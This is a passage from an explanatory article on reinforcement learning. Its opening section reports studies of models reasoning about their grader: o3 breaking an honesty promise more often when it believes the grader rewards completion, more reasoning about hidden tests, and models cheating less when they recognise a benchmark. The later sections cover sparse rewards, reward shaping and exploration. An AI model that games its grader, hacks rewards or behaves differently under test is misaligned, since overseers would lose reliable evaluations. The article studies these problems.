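If Turner is correct, training by reward does not by itself give an agent a motive to seize control of its own reward. But a language model's training data includes a great deal of text about how developers train language models, so the model could form an accurate idea of its grader and act on it. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, devised an experiment to detect whether a model does this. Detecting this is difficult because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically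 as long as the grader rewards what users want.

They therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and a company leadership that values honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The documents never showed how a model should respond, so any difference in behaviour between the copies had to come from what each believed about the grader and the leadership. As a check, the team applied the method to three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively, and it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

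Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 programming evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also trended upward during training, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

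*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend in a simpler setting, where the model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning continued.

Turner's logical point still holds, because the coin agent shows that an agent can earn high reward without any concept of reward. But the point looks weaker as a prediction about large language models than it did in 2022, because more training by reward made o3 more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. The experiment cannot show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, since a model might also please its grader for another reason, such as avoiding modification. The results also come mostly from programming tasks, and a model that thinks about graders there may ignore them in ordinary conversation.

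A model can think about graders without cheating. Researchers at OpenAI tracked o3's written reasoning over part of the same training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). In alignment evaluations, the share of samples in which o3 explicitly said that the scenario was an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The model also reasoned more about hidden tests and scoring, but successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments.

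Later alignment training reduced reasoning about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a test that tempted the model to falsify records, and reduced misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, reasoning about oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model in the first test had stopped thinking about oversight or had stopped writing about it.

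Low rates of cheating are also harder to interpret when a model can recognise a test. Faisal reported in December 2026 that Gray Swan had run leading models through 25 scenarios that invited reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA gave a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

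These large differences suggest that developers can reduce the problem. But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts in an environment built to tempt models into cheating, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line that identified the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment, but it gives a reason to test models in conditions that they cannot easily tell from real use.

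### Defences and their costs

The most common defence is to limit how far the policy can drift from its starting model, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence between the two, as in GRPO. The penalty discourages strange, high-scoring answers, but also good answers that the starting model would rarely have given. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, and that it worked much like stopping training early.

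Early stopping is easy to carry out, since the developer only has to end training before the true score falls. The right time to stop is hard to identify, because the proxy keeps rising after the true score peaks. The developer therefore needs another measure of quality that training does not use, such as regular checks by people. However, a model that recognises these checks can behave well during them and not elsewhere.

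Better graders address the cause of reward hacking, but improving them is never finished. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic described renewed efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. It also admitted that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misalignment.

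*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a method Google DeepMind has tried, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). Suppose an agent weakens a test and passes it several steps later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the earlier step for the success, so the agent learns to weaken tests. Under MONA, each step earns only its own immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of whether the step will prove useful later. The agent then has no incentive to set up a hack over several steps, even one the overseer would fail to detect. But it also has no incentive to carry out a good long-term plan unless the overseer can see in advance why the plan would work.

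## Why learning stalls when rewards are sparse

Rewards can be sparse because only a few of the many things an agent might do earn anything, or because rewards come late, after a long series of actions. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) call rare success "spatial sparsity" and late reward "temporal sparsity", and point out that a task can have either without the other.

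### A lock with 20 switches

For example, an agent might have to open a combination lock by setting each of 20 switches to left or right. It receives a reward of 1 if all 20 are correct and 0 otherwise. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, so an agent that sets the switches at random opens the lock about once in a million attempts. At one attempt per second, this takes 12 days on average, or 34 years with 30 switches.

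Until the first success, the algorithms described earlier have nothing to learn from. If Q-learning starts with estimates of zero, every target is also zero and the estimates don't change. REINFORCE multiplies its update by the return, which is zero. GRPO compares rewards that are all equal, so every advantage is zero. After 500,000 failures, the agent is no more likely to open the lock than it was at the start.

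Ordinary exploration is little help. Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, note that when the path to a reward is long and specific, epsilon-greedy choice with a small $\varepsilon$ is unlikely to find it in a reasonable time. If the agent in the lock example usually sets 10 of the switches wrongly, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it departs from its usual setting of any given switch with a probability of only 5%. It then opens the lock about once in 17 trillion attempts, far less often than if it acted completely at random.

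Rewards would remain rare after the first success. If that success raised the probability of each correct setting from 50% to 55%, the agent would still open the lock only about once in 156,000 attempts.

The wait is long because success is rare, not because each attempt takes many steps. A panel of 1,048,576 buttons, only one of which gives a reward, has the same odds even though the reward follows a single press. A lock that instead gives one point for every correct switch, after the last one is set, isolates the effect of late reward. Random attempts now score 10 points on average, and some score higher than others, so the agent has something to learn from at the start. But it still faces the credit assignment problem, because it sees only the total, and a score of 13 doesn't show which 13 switches were right.

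Averaging is enough to solve this version of the lock. Setting a switch correctly adds one point to the average total, while the other 19 switches make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the agent compares the attempts in which a switch was set to the left with those in which it was set to the right, the difference in average total reaches three standard errors after about 170 attempts. The agent can use the same attempts to test all 20 switches. With 200 switches, it would need about 1,800 attempts, whereas the original lock would have a 61-digit number of combinations.

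Late reward is easier to learn from in this example because each switch contributes separately to the total. If the right setting of one switch depended on the others, simple averages might not reveal it.

### Signal coverage

Language models seldom start from random behaviour. A pretrained model may solve a hard problem in 5% of its attempts, but GRPO can still fail to learn from that problem because it needs a group of attempts with at least one success and one failure.

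Suppose each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All of them succeed with probability $p^n$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Any other result is a mixed group. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, call the probability of a mixed group the task's signal coverage:

$$P_{\text{sig}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

At a success rate of 5%, eight attempts all fail with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$ and almost never all succeed. Coverage, the chance that the attempts include both a success and a failure, is therefore about 34%.

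| Success rate | Coverage, groups of 8 | Coverage, groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% |

The last row shows that coverage also falls when a task becomes too easy. Pu and colleagues saw both extremes in one training run. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, using groups of 32 attempts, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten training steps. Later, groups in which every attempt succeeded came to dominate, though the hardest tasks kept producing mixed groups long after the easy ones had stopped.

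Smaller groups can waste much of the computation. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty, using groups of eight. In 28% to 45% of the groups, all the rewards were equal, so the model learned nothing from them.

When a hard task does produce a mixed group, GRPO gives the rarer outcome the larger advantage. For one success among $n$ attempts, the formulas given earlier yield an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$ for the success and $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for each failure. In a group of 32, these are about +5.57 and −0.18.

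At a success rate of 5% and with groups of eight attempts, about two-thirds of groups contain no success, and about 83% of the rest contain exactly one. A group therefore usually provides either no signal or a large one that depends on a single attempt. If that attempt reached the right answer by luck, or the grader passed it by mistake, the group has no other success to reduce the effect of the error.

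Pu and colleagues suggest that this is why some earlier teams found hard tasks harmful and dropped them from training. When Pu and colleagues removed the hardest tasks from their own training, the final score fell by 6 points. They ran each variant only once, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the drop counts against the idea that hard tasks are harmful in themselves.

### How many successes a run needs

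Coverage describes a single group, but whether a whole run learns anything depends on how many useful groups it collects. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a small text game where the player has a key and a hammer to open a locked chest. The key normally fails one time in five by chance, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. When 5% of locks have changed, two failures with the key raise the probability of a changed lock to 57%, so the player should switch to the hammer.

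The team trained small language models from scratch on millions of such games, which let them control how often a model had seen the switch before reinforcement learning began. When the switch appeared in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it, compared with none of 90 runs when it appeared in at most one in 232. In those 90 runs, using the key still won most games, so reinforcement learning kept favouring the key and cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half.

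The results were close to all or nothing. The game had nine rules of this kind. The agent learned to switch for none of them in 138 of 210 runs, for all nine in 53, and for only some in the other 19.

Before training, the team could compute the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch tools and win. This number predicted how likely a run was to succeed. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned the switch. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did. Runs at a rate of one in 232 had been hopeless, but when the team gave them four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 succeeded, almost exactly as the count predicted. A behaviour that is too rare to learn in a given number of attempts may therefore be learnable with more.

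The number of groups predicted success better than the number of attempts. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch in groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did in groups of 256. In the AppWorld experiments, reducing groups from 32 attempts to 8 lowered performance by 16.4 points, but Pu and colleagues' smaller groups also used only a quarter as many attempts in total, so the two results may not conflict. At a success rate of 5%, four groups of eight include an average of 1.35 mixed groups, meaning groups with both successes and failures, while one group of 32 yields 0.81. A larger group is more likely to provide a learning signal for a particular task, but it doesn't make each attempt more productive.

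The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training method. Changes such as a lower learning rate raised it two or three times. The largest model had only 85 million parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues have not yet tested the count on a large pretrained model.

### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Information theory gives another way to measure the shortage. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability $p$, its result carries on average

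$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At a 50% success rate that is 1 bit, the most a pass or fail can carry. At 5% it is 0.29 bits and at 1% about 0.08. A random attempt at the lock carries about 0.00002 bits. The combination itself amounts to 20 bits, so at that rate the agent needs about a million attempts, in line with the earlier count. A person who showed it the combination would supply all 20 bits at once.

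In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token of existing text, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single token can carry up to about 17 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard problem can run to tens of thousands of tokens and still carry at most 1 bit about whether it succeeded. This difference matters because developers have moved from scaling up pretraining to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes.

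In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called learning from outcome rewards "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three of them reach the right answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. A person would instead review the work and decide which parts had gone well. Karpathy still said that the earlier method of training models only to imitate people was much worse.

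His complaint combines two problems. The straw refers to the small amount of information in each outcome. The wrong turns refer to the problem of credit assignment, which would remain even if half of all attempts succeeded.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that learning depends on more than the amount of information in the reward. Reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and sometimes clear gains within ten. Supervised training on a model's own successful attempts usually achieves less, even though it has a target for every token. The essay speculates that this is because most of the information in pretraining concerns details irrelevant to the task, such as the exact wording of a sentence, while the very small amount of information in an outcome reward is all about success.

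The AppWorld run is consistent with this reply. It used 90 tasks, with 32 attempts per task at each of 90 training steps, for a total of 259,200 attempts. The results carried at most one bit per attempt, or about 32 kilobytes in total. Training on these results raised the model's success rate on new tasks from 22.8% to 79.5%, with the same limits on turns and text.

However, the reply does not apply to a model that never succeeds. According to the same essay, reinforcement learning needs a reasonable success rate at the start and can only make changes that need few bits, so it could not teach a model language from scratch. The low information content of a reward is therefore a serious obstacle when the starting policy is far from success, but a much smaller one when the policy already succeeds occasionally.

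### Whether rarity or delay does more harm

Vastola and Rajan studied rare success and late reward together in a mathematical model simple enough to solve. An agent chooses a series of movements, which add up to its final position, and receives a high reward only if that position is close to a target. A small penalty for effort discourages fast movement. The agent learns with REINFORCE.

Let $d$ be the distance from the target to the point where the agent ends up on average, and let $E = d^2$. The unit of distance is the effective width of the target, which combines the size of the rewarded area with the spread of the agent's random exploration. If the penalty for effort is negligible, the error shrinks at the rate

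$$\frac{dE}{d\tau} = -c\,E\,e^{-E/2}$$

where $\tau$ is training time and $c$ depends on the learning rate and the size of the reward, among other things. Close to the target, the last factor is near 1 and the agent learns quickly. Far away, the agent so seldom lands near the target that the factor is almost zero. An agent that starts five widths from the target takes about 50 times as long to learn as one that starts four widths away. From six widths, it takes nearly 9,000 times as long.

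Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent has to find the target, but it does not grow with the number of time steps. Late reward only adds a second phase of learning, in which the agent already reaches the target and gradually straightens its path to save effort. This phase is slower than the final approach to the target, but it has no exponential delay. Vastola and Rajan also show that the agent can avoid the slowdown from rare success, for example by exploring more widely when it is far from the target.

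Part of the result follows from the task's setup. Only the sum of the movements matters, so extra steps do not make the target harder to hit. On the combination lock, every extra step adds a switch that has to be right, which halves the chance of success. A long task can therefore be exponentially hard if each step adds a new way to fail. The model shows that delay need not cause an exponential slowdown when the chance of success stays the same.

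The more serious omission is noise. Vastola and Rajan assume a small learning rate and many attempts, so they can replace each random update with its average, which has no variance. But variance is why credit assignment takes so many attempts. When the lock gave one point per correct switch, the average effect of each switch was clear from the start, and all 170 attempts were spent separating it from the effects of the other 19. A model without variance leaves out this difficulty and also, as Vastola and Rajan acknowledge, the benefit of using a value function as a baseline.

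They also name other simplifications. The agent chooses all its movements in advance, so an early mistake never puts it in an unfamiliar situation. Each time step has its own parameters, and the policy is linear. A neural network that controls a robot or writes a program has none of these properties.

Their result is therefore good evidence that rare success can slow learning exponentially, but weak evidence that late reward is harmless. The AppWorld run gives some practical support for the view that delay does little harm, because its agent still learned even though it took up to 50 turns before receiving a single pass or fail. However, that agent initially succeeded on over 20% of comparable tasks, so its successes were not rare.

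### How far a distant reward can reach

In algorithms that discount future rewards, the discount rate $\gamma$ also limits the influence of late rewards. As a rule of thumb, an agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which gives 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Rewards beyond this effective horizon still count, but their weight shrinks quickly.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) illustrates the effect with a fork in a path. One branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The other gives 200 four steps later, which is worth $200\gamma^4$ at the fork. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the later reward is worth 131, but at $\gamma = 0.4$ it is worth only 5.12, so an agent that knows exactly where it is will still take the 10. More exploration would not change that choice, because the smaller reward is worth more under the agent's objective.

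They then tested ten discount rates on a foraging task, in which an agent collected 40 rewards from two clusters on a grid. When the clusters were compact, the best discount rate was 0.938, a horizon of about 16 steps. When the rewards were more spread out, it was 0.969, or about 32 steps. Higher discount rates also did better when each cluster held fewer rewards.

The best discount rate was below 1, the highest tested. A longer horizon lets a distant reward count for more, but it also makes each estimate depend on more of the random events in between. The experiment used a small grid and a table of values, and each horizon was about twice the one before, so it locates the best horizon only roughly. Still, it shows that designers should raise the discount rate when rewards are far apart, and that they can raise it too far.

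GRPO, as described earlier, has no such horizon, because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, however far the token is from the end. The final reward therefore reaches even the first token at full strength, but wrong turns in a successful attempt get as much credit as the correct steps.

### Recognising the problem

The check that takes the least compute is to run the starting policy many times on each task before training and count the successes. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, because a policy with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. The table of signal coverage then shows how often a group of a given size would contain both successes and failures.

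The count has to be task by task, because two models with the same average success rate can have different coverage. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on every task has a coverage of 34% in groups of eight. A model that always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average success rate but a coverage of zero.

Developers should also check why attempts fail before blaming the difficulty of the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that attempts often fail for trivial reasons, such as a malformed tool call or a missing box around the final answer. A grader that rejects correct answers also produces zero rewards. The developer can test for this by giving the grader a known correct answer.

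During training, the most direct sign of stalled learning is the share of groups whose rewards are all equal. He and colleagues recorded this share over the first 100 steps of training in 245 configurations, and found that it accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. On average, final accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower when the share was 10 points higher. This relationship must partly reflect the mix of configurations, since a weak model on hard problems will have both many such groups and poor final results. But the share is still useful to track, because it takes no extra work to collect and the loss and accuracy curves can look stable while it rises.

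The share is more useful when the developer counts the all-wrong and all-right groups separately. In one of He and colleagues' models, 24.8% of groups were entirely wrong and 15.2% entirely right. The tasks that produced the wrong groups are too hard for the model, while those that produced the right groups are too easy to teach it anything more.

A flat reward curve is the most visible sign of stalled learning. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model sorted words into categories and earned a reward only for an exact match. The reward stayed near zero for 100,000 attempts, while the policy swung between almost fixed and almost random behaviour. With a reward that gave partial credit for similar answers, the curve rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two rewards use different scales, so this doesn't show how many more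 exact matches the model produced, but it shows that the model could learn something from the task.

Reward can rise during training while the behaviour that training is meant to produce becomes rarer, so the developer has to track that behaviour too. In the game with the key and the hammer, for example, a model could keep winning most of its games with the key while using the hammer less often. A single failed run is also weak evidence, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that, near the threshold, runs with the same settings could succeed completely or fail completely.

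## Getting learning started when rewards are sparse

### Extra rewards for progress

Shaping adds rewards for progress towards the goal. Designers often try it first because it changes only the reward. However, the agent may learn to collect the added rewards without ever finishing the task.

Randløv and Alstrøm described the best-known case of rewarding progress and getting unwanted behaviour in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, because each lap earned reward on the stretch towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

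Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid such loops in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that adding $F$ to the reward never changes which policies are optimal, and that a shaping reward of any other form changes the best policy in at least some environments. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can therefore be sure of preserving the optimal policies only by using a shaping reward of the same form as $F$.

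The added terms cancel along a path. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, they sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in between is added when the agent enters it and subtracted when the agent leaves, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That depends only on where the attempt began, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

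Suppose the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal in metres, with no discounting. A lap that takes it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns +10 and −10, for a total of zero. If only approaching the goal were rewarded, the same lap would earn +10 every time.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must be zero wherever an attempt can end, including when a time limit cuts it off. Suppose a pit lies next to the goal and has a potential of 0.9 because it is close. An agent that starts at a potential of zero and falls in would keep 0.9 points, almost as much as the 1 point for reaching the goal. If the pit's potential is zero, the agent loses all the shaping reward it earned on the way when it falls in.

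The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent finds it any sooner. Small steps can even earn a reward with the wrong sign. With the bicycle's potential and $\gamma = 0.99$, riding away from the goal, from 100 metres to 100.5, earns $0.99 \times (-100.5) + 100$, or about +0.5. Later shaping rewards cancel this gain, but early in training the agent may not have learned that.

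Wiewiora proved in 2003 that potential-based shaping also has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial Q-values, so it is closely related to Sutton and Barto's advice to put the designer's knowledge into the first guess at the value function. The starting values still matter. Müller and Kudenko gave Q-learning a perfect potential, the true value of every state, on a 25 by 25 grid. It found the way quickly when its estimates started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or +1. With this potential, the shaped reward is exactly 0 for the best action and negative for every other action. If all estimates start too low, trying a poor action can make it look better than the best action, which is still untried. If they start too high, the agent has to try everything. Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can correct the mismatch.

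Shaping needs a measure of progress, and some tasks have none. On the lock with 20 switches, a designer who doesn't know the combination cannot tell which settings are closer to it.

### Demonstrations, teachers and easier tasks

Another remedy is to start with a policy that already succeeds sometimes. If an agent sets each of the 20 switches correctly half the time, it opens the lock about once in a million attempts. If it has learned by imitating an expert and sets each switch correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about once in eight attempts, so even imperfect imitation produces enough rewards for reinforcement learning to improve the policy.

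*ZeroHero* (2026) trained small language agents first to imitate an expert and then with PPO. In Crafter, a survival game, the expert reached 12 achievements per episode, and the agent reached 14.3 by the end of training. On household tasks, an agent solved half of the validation tasks after imitation and 93.3% after PPO. In a simulated web shop, however, even the better run finished at 67.2%, below the expert's 70%.

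Pretraining on ordinary text plays the same role for language models and has the same weakness, which is that a policy rarely tries actions that were rare in its examples. In the game with the key and the hammer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a rare but correct action even rarer.

A teacher can also guide the agent during training. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language-action model as the teacher. This kind of network turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. The model was slow and succeeded only about 40% of the time, so they queried it on at most a fifth of the steps and used only the direction of the movements it suggested. An extra loss term penalised the angle between the agent's movement and the teacher's.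 If the teacher suggested 5 centimetres to the left and the agent moved 1 centimetre to the left, the penalty was zero. They queried the teacher less often as the reward improved, and stopped permanently once the improvement was clear.

Across nine simulated tasks with simplified rewards, the guided agents succeeded in 78.1% of test episodes within a set training budget, against 34.2% for plain PPO. A version that copied the size of the teacher's movements as well as their direction reached only 35.3%. When Moroncelli and colleagues averaged success over all of training, the gap was smaller, at 78.4% against 61.8%, which suggests that much of the benefit was faster learning. Results also varied widely between runs. On one pick-and-place task, the guided agents averaged 65.9%, with a confidence interval of 0 to 100%.

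The method still needs a teacher whose guidance is roughly right, and such teachers often need resource-intensive training on the robot's own surroundings. The agents also learned from exact object positions that the simulator supplied. On a real arm with a camera-based detector, they succeeded in 70% of attempts at lifting a cube and 80% at pick-and-place, but only 20% at turning a peg upright.

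A curriculum orders tasks from easy to hard. On the lock, the designer could set 15 switches correctly and leave five to the agent, which would then succeed once in 32 random attempts. When the agent has learned those five, the designer leaves it a sixth switch, and the success rate drops only to about 50%. The agent thus avoids a one-in-a-million search. But the designer must know the combination, or at least be able to start attempts partway to the goal.

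Where that is impossible, training can begin with easier tasks instead of easier starting points. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) used a pass-or-fail reward to train a model that initially succeeded in about 2% of episodes on three sets of robot tasks and 0.4% on a set of longer tasks. In groups of eight attempts, those rates would give a signal coverage of about 15% and 3%. Training began with the three easier sets, then added the longer tasks, and finally added two tasks, from another collection, that the model had almost never completed at first.

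Curricula depend on skills carrying over from one task to the next. Sotirchos and colleagues warn that they often rely on hand-made measures of difficulty, and that a badly designed curriculum can teach habits that hurt later.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the search for novelty

All of these methods require someone to know something about the solution. Researchers who wanted agents to find rewards unaided spent years on one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. The player explores an underground temple full of traps and earns the first reward by picking up a key. Reaching the key takes a long series of exact moves down ladders, along a rope and over a rolling skull, and the player loses a life by falling.

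In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a deep Q-learning agent that matched or beat a professional games tester on many of 49 Atari games. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The agent explored by sometimes taking random actions (an epsilon-greedy strategy), and these almost never led it to the key that earns the first points.

The next advance came from exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. A simple bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ counts visits to state $s$ and $\beta$ sets the size. The first visit earns $\beta$ and the hundredth earns a tenth of that, so the agent gradually moves on. Exact counts don't help when the states are video images, since almost every image differs slightly from the others. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues therefore used a model of the images the agent had already seen to estimate how familiar an image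 was. Their agent reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the same agent without the bonus reached two.

In 2018 Burda and colleagues replaced the count with a prediction error. They fixed one network with random weights and trained a second to predict its output. The second network predicts well for familiar images and badly for new ones, so its error can serve as the bonus. Their agent averaged about 8,000 points, more than an average human player.

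Curiosity of this kind can fix on random noise, such as static on a television, which is the standard example. An agent that gets a bonus for anything it cannot predict may watch the screen forever, because it can never learn to predict the next image. Counting has a similar problem. If every image of static counts as a new state, the agent gets the full bonus for each one, but only a tenth of it for a useful corridor it has crossed 100 times. Burda and colleagues' fixed network removes part of the problem because its output for a given image never changes, but a steady supply of new images can still attract the agent. A bonus is also a form of shaping, usually not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. Designers often reduce the bonus as training goes on.

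Ecoffet and colleagues identified another weakness in 2019. An agent that finds a promising room may not reach it again, because it keeps exploring on the way back. If the route takes 100 exact moves and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent arrives with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

The Go-Explore method returns the agent to a place it has already reached, then explores from there. It keeps an archive of these places, each with the saved state of the game. It picks a promising place, restores the saved game, makes random moves and adds any new places to the archive. It shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels to decide which screens count as the same place. Once it has found a high-scoring route, it trains a policy to follow that route reliably, using a curriculum in which attempts begin near the end of the route and then start further and further back.

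Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points, and more than 650,000 when given hand-written information about the player's position, room and keys. Its score therefore depends heavily on a good definition of a place. It also relies on restoring saved games, which is impossible for a physical robot.

Sotirchos and colleagues avoid relying on a saved game by training a policy to walk to a chosen place and explore from there. They pick places at the edge of what the agent knows, and measure how well it knows the way by multiplying the familiarity scores of the states along the path. A state with nine visits scores 0.9, so a path of ten such states scores about 0.35, and the agent still needs to practise it. Their method beat the main alternatives they tested, but the tests used small environments with discrete actions.

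### Learning from the goal the agent reached

Hindsight relabelling lets a policy learn from a failed attempt by changing the attempt's goal afterwards. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) introduced the method. If a robot arm has to push a puck to a mark on the left of a table and the puck stops on the right, the reward is zero. The algorithm stores this attempt and a copy in which the goal is the spot where the puck stopped, so the same movements earn a reward of 1. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, it learns from many such copies which movements send the puck to which spots, including those on the left.

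The method requires goals that the agent could reach by accident and a reward that the algorithm can recompute for a new goal. It also needs a learning rule, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal.

Relabelling can't help an agent discover a goal that nobody has described. On the lock with a hidden combination, it would teach the agent to enter any combination on request, which the agent could already do, but not which one opens the lock.

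### Making more attempts

If the policy succeeds occasionally, the developer can simply make more attempts at each task. Signal coverage, the chance that a group mixes successes and failures, is close to $1 - (1-p)^n$ when the success rate $p$ is small. To reach a coverage of $\tau$, the group size $n$ must satisfy

$$1 - (1-p)^n \ge \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

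At a success rate of 1%, 90% coverage takes $\ln 0.1 / \ln 0.99 \approx 229.1$ attempts, so the group needs 230. It needs 45 at a success rate of 5% and 2,302 at 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, 90% coverage takes $2.3/p$ attempts, where $p$ is the success rate.

Pu and colleagues propose this formula as a starting point, with $p$ estimated from a trial run on the hardest tasks. A short trial gives a poor estimate. One success in 100 attempts could come from a true rate of 5% or one well below 0.1%, and the formula's group sizes for those rates differ by a factor of more than 50.

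With a fixed number of attempts, using more groups can be better than using larger ones, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found. Large groups make more sense when the training set is small and the developer wants its hardest tasks to contribute to almost every update.

In their experiments, it also helped to repeat problems and to continue one run rather than restart. With the same number of groups of four, 6 of 10 runs learned the rare action when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 times, because the chance of success on a problem grew with practice. Restarting lost that progress. One long run succeeded in 9 of 10 cases, but when they split the same budget into eight fresh starts, all eight failed in 7 of 10 cases.

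### Pass or fail on AppWorld

The argument for making more attempts is based largely on the AppWorld experiments that Pu and colleagues reported in September 2026. Other teams had added step-by-step rewards, expert demonstrations or libraries of skills. Pu and colleagues used no demonstrations and kept the reward sparse, giving 1 to an attempt that passed every unit test and 0 to any other.

The trained model completed 86.9% of the tasks on the normal test set and 67.6% on the harder one, which includes apps absent from training. It topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. The next-best reported result for a trained model, which used the same base model, was 75.2% on the normal set.

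Those two figures come from a single run with twice as many turns as in training. Over four such runs, the trained model averaged 83.2% and 66.1%, compared with 32.4% and 19.7% for the untrained model with the same limits. With the training limits, the trained model averaged 79.5% and 54.6%, so the extra turns account for more than 11 points on the harder set.

The team then retrained the model with one setting changed at a time and measured the effect on the 79.5%.

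| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch of attempts instead of one | −17.4 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for drifting from the base model | −7.0 |
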